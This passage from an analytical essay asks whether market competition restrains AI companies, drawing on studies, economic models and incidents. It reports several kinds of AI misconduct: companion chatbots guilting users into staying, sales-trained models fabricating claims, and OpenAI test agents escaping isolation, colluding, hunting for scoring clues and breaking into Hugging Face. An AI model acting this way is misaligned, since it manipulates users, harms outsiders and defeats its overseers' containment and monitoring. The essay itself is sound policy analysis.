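where *F(θ)* is the share of customers with a valuation below *θ* and *f(θ)* measures how densely customers cluster around it. If valuations are spread evenly, this comes to *2θ − 1*, which is negative for everyone below one half. A platform that sold only subscriptions would then offer the lower half of its customers nothing useful, even though they would get some benefit from the service.

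Advertising income can make it profitable to serve some of these people, but in the model, plans that carry some advertisements become worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. Premium subscribers then have a less attractive plan to fall back on, so the platform can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

Ji and colleagues find settings in which a moderate limit on advertising leaves customers better off overall than either a ban or no limit. They also find that cheaper computing can reduce the number of advertisements while raising advertising revenue, because a better assistant makes each remaining advertisement more valuable. The platform in their model is a monopoly, so we can't tell from these results how rivals would affect it. Still, the results make it hard to say that advertising simply harms users. In the United States, Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill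 with a narrower restriction, a ban on chatbot advertising to minors.

### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Most sell subscriptions and extras, and some carry advertising, all of which bring in more money if people stay longer. This makes the apps a good place to look for real cases of version B. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when a user says goodbye. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and more than half did among some of the longest.

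The researchers tested six popular apps 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or by ignoring the goodbye. PolyBuzz replied manipulatively in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, which promotes mental wellbeing, never did.

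The results don't correspond neatly to how the apps make money. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, carried advertisements, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. The test also can't show that anyone at these companies planned the replies. A model that has learned from romantic fiction might plead with a departing user without being instructed to. Still, a company that measures success by session length has little reason to look for such replies.

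De Freitas and colleagues then built their own AI companion and asked 1,161 American adults to talk to it for 15 minutes. Each person said goodbye, received one of six replies and could leave at once or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and said how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
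|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking for longer, though they didn't enjoy it more. Those who stayed for the hint were mostly curious, while some of the others were angry and wrote back to complain. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were also polite about it, as if they might hurt the program's feelings. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect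 didn't depend on a long relationship with the companion.

The last column matters most for the market theory. People said they would abandon an app that grabbed or begged, so competition may well remove replies like these. The hint kept people longest and made them no more likely to abandon the app than a neutral farewell did, so a company that tried all six replies and kept the most profitable one would choose the hint. The evidence is limited because the second group only imagined using the app. The extra time was also less than a minute and a half, though an app can repeat the trick every evening.

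### Training a model to win customers

A company that trains a model on whatever wins customers can end up with manipulative replies without choosing them one by one. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this kind of training with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about eight billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training, and another 1,024 for testing.

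The audience was simulated. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, played 20 people with different biographies, who read two competing messages, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred, threw the other away and trained the model to write more like the winner. If *a* is the product description and *m* the winning message, training minimises

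*L = −E[log π(m | a)]*,

where *π(m | a)* is the model's probability of writing that message and *E* is an average over the training examples. The second method, text feedback, adds another term that trains the model to predict the comments of all 20 listeners as well. It can thus learn which parts of a pitch they liked. Neither method rewards lying, and the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful.

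They measured success by having each trained model compete against its untrained version. A 6.3% increase in sales means that the trained model won 56.3% of these contests, not that a shop would sell 6.3% more products. To measure misconduct, they had GPT-4o compare each message with the original description or article and look for false or harmful content. People who checked 100 of its verdicts mostly agreed with them, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten cases in which they saw encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

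El and Zou report a 6.3% rise in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. One pitch from a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing raised the number of dead from 78 to 80.

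The summary's figures for sales and elections combine results from different training runs. For instance, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation comes from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. The results are less dramatic when each gain is matched with the misconduct of the same model.

| Task and misconduct | Model and method | Contests won, above 50% | Misconduct before | Misconduct after | Relative change |
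|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
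| Social media, disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 188.6% increase amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred, because Qwen started from a very low rate. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about one more misleading pitch in every 300. Both changes are small, but a company that sends millions of messages would send thousands more false or misleading ones.

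Success and misconduct didn't always rise together. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. On the sales task, Qwen won barely more contests after training, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose by about half, from 0.91% to between 1.27% and 1.43%. It may have picked up a salesman's style without becoming more persuasive. The pattern was also weaker when El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple profiles of age, sex, education and income. Populism and misrepresentation still increased, but election disinformation stayed the same on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

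The simulation predicted one result with real people, who chose the trained Llama model's pitches over the original ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the model's success rate in simulation. But these people only read the pitches. They didn't buy the products, so none of them could find out that the watch case wasn't silicone and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge to punish a fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

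The study therefore tests only one source of income. A seller who earns money from the first click, like the models in training, loses nothing if the customer is disappointed afterwards. A shop that depends on repeat customers and good reviews would lose some income, at least when the customer could discover the lie. The much larger models in commercial use, with more safety training, might also resist better, but El and Zou didn't test that. OpenAI rejected the election task when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through its service, but they found no similar restriction on sales or social media.

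### Amodei's case for selling to businesses

Dario Amodei thinks a company can avoid much of this by choosing its customers. A business that pays for Claude doesn't want its staff addicted to it. Amodei told Kahn that consumer businesses, by contrast, tend to sell their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. He expects this to produce "AI slop" and chatbots that act as "AI girlfriends". He doesn't object to either in principle, but said, "I'm not sure the incentives point toward the good way."

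Amodei has an obvious interest in this argument, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, but it is still a good argument about attention. Suppose the users of versions A and B are office workers who earn $30 an hour. The ten extra minutes that B takes up each day cost their employer $5 per worker, far more than any likely difference in the price of the software. An employer who noticed would choose A, so a company that wanted the contract would offer A.

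Competition works less well when a company pays for an AI system and other people feel the effects, because the seller can please the company while making those people worse off. A delivery firm might buy a system to plan its drivers' routes and judge it by parcels per hour. If the best-scoring system leaves no time for lunch, the drivers can complain but can't cancel the contract. An airline might buy a chatbot to handle refund requests. The version that persuades the most passengers to give up could save the airline the most money and win the renewal, and the passengers would have no say.

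El and Zou's elections task has the same structure. A campaign that bought the trained model would get the extra votes it paid for, but the model's disinformation would reach voters. Voters would be no better off if the seller moved from advertising to enterprise contracts. The seller might even hear less about the problem, because it would be talking to customers who benefit.

Amodei himself worries that AI will displace workers on a large scale. An employer may buy an AI system because it lets him do the same work with fewer people, and a more reliable system serves that purpose better. Whether or not society gains overall, the seller's sales figures don't reflect the harm to workers who lose their jobs. Enterprise contracts remove one bad incentive, the reward for wasting people's time, but the seller still has good reasons to serve the customer even when that harms workers.

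### Competing by refusing advertising

A company can also promise consumers that it won't carry advertising. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), a proposal for redesigning websites for AI agents, predicts that users will prefer assistants without advertisements, though it offers no data on this. OpenAI evidently thinks some people will pay to avoid advertisements, since it sells its more expensive plans as ad-free.

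Buyers can partly check such a promise, which gives it an advantage over most promises about safety. Anyone can see whether a banner appears beside the answer. It is much harder to spot a recommendation that a sponsor has paid for and a model has woven "very naturally" into its advice, so buyers have to trust the company about hidden advertising.

A company that gives up advertising also has to replace the revenue, which in the example was $12 a month for each user of A and $18 for each user of B. It must charge users or find businesses to pay, and some people won't subscribe or can't afford to. They will probably go to a rival that carries advertisements, so an ad-free company can do well with the customers who can pay while changing very little for the rest.

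An app without advertisements can still have reasons to hold people's attention. When De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps, Replika and Character.ai carried no advertisements but sold premium extras, and each replied manipulatively to more than a quarter of goodbyes. Flourish had neither advertisements nor premium extras, and none of its replies to goodbyes were manipulative. It is also a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and it markets itself on mental health. The test included only one app of this kind, so there is no way to tell whether its income, its purpose or its founders' values made the difference.

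## Harm to people who are not customers

Subscribers, employers and advertisers can all stop paying an AI company, but many of the people its products affect have never paid it anything. Suppose a debt collector buys an AI system that telephones people who owe money. The system recovers more than the old call centre did, so the collector renews the contract and recommends the system to other firms. But a man who shares a name with one of the debtors gets six calls a day about a loan he never took out. The seller's renewal rate and customer ratings don't reflect the harm to him. They may even be higher because the system calls so persistently, if that also gets more money out of real debtors.

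Customer satisfaction is therefore evidence only of how a system treats its customers. Better information for customers wouldn't help the man either, because the collector could know all about the wrong calls and still think the system was worth its price.

### Who can withhold payment

A reader can find people like him by listing everyone a system affects, marking those who can withhold payment from the seller, and asking what the rest can do. The list for the debt collector's system might look like this.

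| Who is affected | Can they withhold payment from the AI company? | What else can they do? |
|---|---|---|
| The debt collector | Yes | Ask for changes |
| The collector's staff | No | Complain to their employer, or leave |
| People who owe money | No | Complain to a regulator or sue |
| The man with the same name | No | The same, or block the number |
| A bank whose calls people no longer answer | No | Very little |

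A protest may never reach the AI company. If a regulator fines the collector, the AI company loses nothing unless the collector then demands a more careful system. The bank would struggle to single out a firm to complain about, because dozens of firms have taught its customers to ignore unknown numbers.

A person harmed by a product they didn't buy can still be a customer of the company that made it. The man might subscribe to a chatbot from the company that sold the calling system. If he cancelled in anger, the company would lose $20 a month and probably never learn why.

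### A safeguard worth $3.5 million that nobody buys

Suppose a safeguard costs an AI company $2 million a year. It prevents $0.5 million of harm to customers and $5 million of harm to other people, so society gains a net $3.5 million. But customers would pay at most $0.5 million for the safeguard, so the company would lose at least $1.5 million a year by adding it.

With 100,000 customers, the safeguard costs $20 per customer, and for each customer it saves that customer $5 and strangers $50. If the company raised its price by $20, a rival could leave out the safeguard, charge less and win over every customer who considered only their own costs. Customers who care about strangers might stay, but only if they valued preventing a dollar of harm to someone else at 30 cents or more of their own money. They would be paying $15 more than they save, which is 30% of the $50 saved for strangers.

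In Daughety and Reinganum's model, buyers suffer all the harm. If *h<sub>c</sub>(x)* is instead the harm to customers, *h<sub>o</sub>(x)* the harm to outsiders and *c(x)* the cost of care, the firm minimizes

*h<sub>c</sub>(x) + c(x)*,

while a planner concerned with everyone would minimize

*h<sub>c</sub>(x) + h<sub>o</sub>(x) + c(x)*.

Adding competitors doesn't make a firm count harm to people who are not its customers. It may even make matters slightly worse, because a firm with thin margins couldn't choose to spend $1.5 million on strangers as a more profitable one could.

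The customers in this example are nearly indifferent to the harm, as people usually are when they put a load on shared systems. An AI assistant might answer a question by downloading hundreds of pages from a small museum's website. The user gets a good answer and never hears about the museum's larger hosting bill. The calculation changes if customers want the harmful output, or if the system does something that nobody asked for.

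| Customers' position | Value of the safeguard to customers | Value to outsiders | Cost | Does the seller add it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They want the harmful output | −$1 million | $5 million | $2 million | No |
| They are nearly indifferent | $0.5 million | $5 million | $2 million | No |
| They didn't ask for the harm and could suffer it too | $2.5 million | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |

A fraudster who wants convincing letters will pay less for a system that refuses to write them, so the seller loses sales in addition to the money it spends on the safeguard. But a business whose AI agent might break into a stranger's computers has reason to worry that the agent will break into its own, and it may pay for a safeguard that also protects the stranger. If market competition protects outsiders at all, it is most likely to do so where the same safeguard protects the customer.

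### Grok and the women in the photographs

Elon Musk's company xAI owns the social network X and makes the chatbot Grok. Users on X can ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users soon flooded the account with requests to undress real women and children or put them in sexual poses. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

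They used AI models to classify 525,000 of these images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total (41%) were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about 3 million in all. The center's count included men and children, and anyone in swimwear or underwear.

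The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. Neither organisation's totals separate people who had agreed to the pictures from people who hadn't.

The only usage figure from the company counts against the market theory. On 6 January, X's head of product wrote that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. That makes it unlikely that X acted because disgusted users were leaving in large numbers. It doesn't prove that the images were good for business, because he didn't mention them and other news may have drawn people to the site.

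On 8 January, X limited image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. The number of images fell significantly, but the limit didn't protect the women in the photographs from paying customers, who could still use the tool. The next week X said that nobody could ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, according to Conger and colleagues. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website. The app was still undressing real people, according to reports noted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

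By then there had been a global outcry, and governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations. X's response therefore can't be credited to pressure from customers, and the published facts don't show how much each of the other pressures contributed.

Some of the women were ordinary users of X and could have closed their accounts. That would have cost X a little advertising income, but it wouldn't have removed any of the pictures. One woman replied to an image of herself and demanded its immediate deletion, which was about as much as she could do on her own.

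A large company that refuses to make such images can evidently prevent a great deal of harm even if smaller rivals don't follow, though it gives up some business. A defender of X might say that a refusal would only have sent people to other tools that already existed, but one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, a tiny fraction of Grok's output in nine days.

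### What competition did to emissions tests

Car exhaust testing is an older industry in which a fault that customers want can also be measured. Many American states require regular tests, and most let private garages carry them out. Drivers want their cars to pass, while the people who breathe the fumes want dirty cars to fail. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined whether competition between garages made them more lenient, using records of all 28 million computer-based tests at 11,423 garages in New York State from 2007 to 2010.

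The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could attract drivers by being lenient but not by charging less. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs could bring in far more than the test fee.

Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and found 1.6 on average. They compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood and year. Each extra rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Since 7% of cars failed, that is about one more pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

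Busy areas might simply have cleaner cars or better mechanics, so the researchers looked at groups in which competition should matter more or less.

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.089 |
| Cars from 1996–2000, whose results are easier to fake | +0.254 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages | No clear change |
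| Established garages | +0.073 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.293 |

Another 442 garages tested only the vehicles of their own fleets, such as those of police departments and universities. They had no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise when other garages were nearby. Cleaner cars can't easily explain all these differences. Still, the researchers inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it, and garages choose where to open, so the researchers say the results can't definitively prove that competition was the cause.

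The study estimates that if no garage had had a rival nearby, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years, or about one in 700. But a few very dirty cars produce much of the pollution, and the study suggests that each wrongly passed car might pollute 20 times as much as an average one. If so, the extra passes did as much damage as adding nearly 800,000 average cars to the roads.

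All this happened while the state was regulating the garages. In 2010 it audited every garage at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a later study of carmakers that also linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions.

AI companies have the same incentive as New York's garages, because a person who is refused by one chatbot can try another within seconds, much more easily than a driver can cross town to another garage. The results for new garages are a reason to watch AI companies that have few customers and need to win some quickly. The size of the effect in New York doesn't apply to AI, though, because the garages couldn't compete on price, whereas AI companies compete on price, speed and much else, and because a chatbot's refusal is not a legally required test.

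The closest parallel to vehicle inspection may be the outside evaluation of AI systems for safety. If developers pay for their own evaluations and can choose among several firms, an evaluator known for failing systems may lose work to a more lenient one. Customers who trusted the resulting certificates could then be exposed to dangers the evaluation should have caught, much as New Yorkers breathe exhaust from cars that should have failed inspection.

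### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Nobody wanted what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, whereas drivers had wanted their tests passed and Grok's users had wanted their pictures. OpenAI was internally testing its models' ability to attack computer systems, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this improved their scores.

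Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's later account adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials to the company's messaging platform. Some private test data ended up in a public dataset. In July updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

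OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked, so those customers would have noticed nothing. A survey of ChatGPT subscribers that July could have found them fully satisfied while OpenAI's agents were moving through another company's servers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, contained it, and disclosed it on 16 July before it knew whose agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led the company to link the intrusion to its agents the next day. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face, made its role public on 21 July and withdrew the main model involved, which it had never intended to release. It has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and it delayed some of its training.

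The incident is a good test of Robin Hanson's argument that AI makers and their customers suffer most of the harm from misbehaviour, and so have good reason to watch for it. Agents also disrupted OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to one of them, and OpenAI describes the repairs as expensive. But this danger did not make the company watch closely enough. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, and the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

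OpenAI was not running the protections it had built for customers. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

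The company had a respectable reason for switching some safeguards off. It wanted to know the most its models could do, partly to decide what protections the public versions needed. Even so, the market theory's best hope for outsiders fails here. Customers could pay for a safer ChatGPT, and did get one, but its safeguards didn't protect Hugging Face from a model that no customer had used.

### Whether such cases are rare

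In a passage reprinted by Marginal Revolution, Hanson concedes that competition sometimes leads firms to "hurt us all a little via things like pollution", but says such cases are rare. He might mean that few uses of a product hurt outsiders, that few companies allow it, or that the total harm to outsiders is small. Even if few uses hurt outsiders, the total harm could be large. If one output in 10,000 harmed a stranger, a company whose systems produced 100 million outputs a day would harm 10,000 strangers daily.

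Hanson is probably right about most uses of AI, since a person who asks for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula rarely harms a third party. The emissions study partly supports him, because competition changed only a small fraction of test results. But the same study shows that a small fraction of the cars caused a large share of the damage, so counting cases isn't enough to judge the harm.

His choice of pollution is also awkward because pollution is routine. Cars pollute on almost every journey, which is why economists use pollution as a standard example of an externality. Much of the load that AI systems place on other people's websites would be similarly routine.

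The two AI cases can't show how common such harm is, because both became known by being spectacular. They do show that a single product or test can cause a lot of it. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated cases of its models doing the same kind of thing. Nobody could have included those cases in an estimate before that search. The claim that such harm is rare is therefore a guess about the total, and anyone who relies on that claim needs a way to find the cases that customers have no reason to report.

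### Reputation, staff and business partners

Defenders of the market can reply that companies care about more than their customers' direct experience. Bad publicity may put off buyers who were never in danger, good employees may refuse to work for a company they are ashamed of, and business partners may leave. In the worked example, the company would add the safeguard if leaving it out was likely to cost more than $1.5 million in lost business and staff, which is less than the outsiders' $5 million.

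The Hugging Face case partly supports this reply, because it didn't take harm to customers to make AI companies respond. OpenAI published a long technical report, invited outside investigators in, and won praise for its candour. Anthropic searched its own records, which suggests that one company's embarrassment can make a rival more careful.

But Hugging Face was an unusually powerful victim. It had security staff who could detect an attack, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, could get a meeting with OpenAI's executives. A small museum with an unexplained hosting bill would have had trouble getting a reply to its email. Delangue asked the executives to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks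 OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* notes that in late July OpenAI had not publicly agreed to provide the computing resources or release the agents' records.

Even Hugging Face could see only what had happened on its own systems, and it depended on OpenAI, the company that had harmed it, for the rest. The outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. They didn't assess the earlier warnings or OpenAI's plans to prevent another incident, so the public knows about both mainly from OpenAI.

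The reply about staff has a similar weakness. Employees at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in May, but that information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. Conscientious employees protect outsiders only if they understand what they are seeing and someone with authority listens.

Grok's own account posted the pictures publicly, so it was clear which company was responsible. X eventually restricted that account but not the app and website, where users could make sexual images in private. A company worried only about its reputation would have done the same, though X may have judged that private images do less harm because fewer people see them.

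A business can also attract customers by being known for a practice that harms other people. A garage known for passing cars that might fail an emissions test attracts more drivers, and people with asthma can't trace an attack to a test the garage faked two years earlier.

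## What rivalry does to the time and money spent on safety

A company in a hurry may release a careless product even if its customers can recognise a danger and would leave because of it. Suppose two companies finish similar AI models on the same day. Each could spend two months testing for faults that would otherwise cost it $150 million in refunds and lost business. A company without a rival would run the tests, because its customers would wait and the delay would cost it perhaps $20 million. With a rival, the same delay might cost $200 million, because many customers would sign up with whichever company released first. Both companies then skip the tests, even though the faults would still cost each of them $150 million.

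When AI companies compete on quality, they work on speed, accuracy and price, which customers notice on the first day, and their products get better every few months. Testing for rare faults takes time and produces nothing a customer can see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this trade-off, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor.

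### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of the problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

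A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper calls *e* enmity, but a company could have a high *e* without hating anyone, because it would earn very little by coming second.

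Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by accepting safety just below *s* − *d*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so that is what it can expect from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The rival therefore stays behind as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

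The leader can choose safety of at most *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1, without giving its rival a reason to overtake it. With a lead *d* of 0.2 and *e* = 1, it chooses safety of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.4, it can raise safety to 0.5. The rival would then get 0.3 whether or not it overtook the leader, so it has no reason to try.

Nobody in this race is ignorant or reckless. Both the leader and its rival would prefer the leader to be safer, but if the leader took more care, the rival would overtake it with an even more dangerous system.

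More teams make close rivals more likely. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.6.

| How much teams mind losing | What they know about capabilities | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | Nothing, even about their own | 70% | 88% |
| *e* = 1 | Everything | 80% | 90% |
| *e* = 0.4 | Nothing, even about their own | 25% | 70% |
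| *e* = 0.4 | Everything | 52% | 75% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams have more to gain by cutting precautions when they can see their rivals' progress. A team that sees a rival just behind it has to cut precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for AI because the public leaderboards that help buyers compare models also show developers how close their rivals are.

For some values in the model, adding teams makes disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

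These percentages describe an imaginary race and can't serve as forecasts. The race has one prize and ends when a team wins it. Teams also can't make their AI safer and more capable at once, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did for chatbots. Most importantly, the model has no customers who could refuse to buy the winner's AI because it seems dangerous, or return to a careful team after a careless one hurt them.

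Suppose customers can see how safe each system is, and their preference for safety makes up for half the ground a firm loses by taking precautions. The rival would then have to give up twice as much safety as before to overtake the leader, so the leader could maintain a safety level of *2d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If customers' preference made up for all the lost ground, the trade-off would disappear. But customers would have to judge safety before the race was over, and a firm whose AI made it overwhelmingly powerful might no longer need their business.

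### Newer models, with customers or with a clock

Recent papers have added customers to the economics of AI safety, but they usually leave out the race to sell first. In Tsoy's model, competition makes businesses spend more on safety, but the steps happen in a fixed order. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, then the businesses bargain with it over fees, add their own safety training, and decide how much to sell. No business can gain by selling a month before the others, so the result describes competition for customers without time pressure.

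*Trust or Check?* (2026) comes closer to modelling customers who learn, because its users deal repeatedly with developers and adjust how much they trust them. Developers choose between a safe system, which costs more to make, and an unsafe one, which may harm the user and get the developer punished by an institution. When enforcement is weak, unsafe strategies can persist or even dominate. In this model, users' ability to withdraw their trust isn't always enough to make safe development profitable.

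In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models a race between three companies whose goals do not include winning customers. The companies are developing AI that can speed up AI research, and each decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its next system more capable. In the main scenario, they devote 50% to this and 5% to safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. In 18 months, they go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to give the three companies the best joint result, the same progress takes 69 months.

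The companies go too fast for two reasons. A catastrophe would destroy all three, so each counts only about a third of the danger its own speed adds. Arriving earlier also improves each company's chance of winning the market. In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the companies race and 4.1% under the common rule. If every company kept racing but put 25% of its computing power into safety research, the probability would fall only to 53.6%. Safety spending helps in this model, but it can't replace time, because safety researchers need months to learn how to make later systems less dangerous.

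Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treated it as the upper end of a range. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, and then made the contest important enough in the model to produce that choice. The model is therefore better at showing how much rivalry is needed to explain such a race than at showing that real companies are in one.

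Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. This result and the finding that information is dangerous can both hold, because the two models cover different problems. A company has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close, and a reason to doubt any agreement to slow down if it can't see what the rival is doing.

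Evidence from people is scarcer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, and once both players in a pair had chosen it, they were more likely to keep choosing it. The participants weren't running companies, but the result is consistent with the evidence from the New York garages, where competition mattered most for newcomers without an established clientele. It suggests that a company that is behind may deserve more attention than the market leader.

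### When rivals have reason to be careful together

Askell and colleagues treat such a race as a collective action problem, in which companies would all be better off if they were all careful, but each expects to gain by hurrying. Some collective action problems benefit the public. In a price war, the companies would all like higher prices, but customers pay less because the companies can't agree to raise them. AI companies could keep competing on price and features while cooperating only on a minimum of safety work.

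Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 12 and the careful one earns 2. Whatever the rival does, a company earns 2 more by rushing, so both rush and earn 4 each. Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the example.

| Factor | What it means for a company | Change in the example that would help |
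|---|---|---|
| High trust | It is confident that its rival will be careful | A higher chance that the rival is careful |
| Shared upside | It gains a lot if both are careful | The 10 rises |
| Low exposure | It loses little by being careful alone | The 2 rises |
| Low advantage | It gains little by rushing while its rival is careful | The 12 falls |
| Shared downside | It does badly if both rush | The 4 falls |

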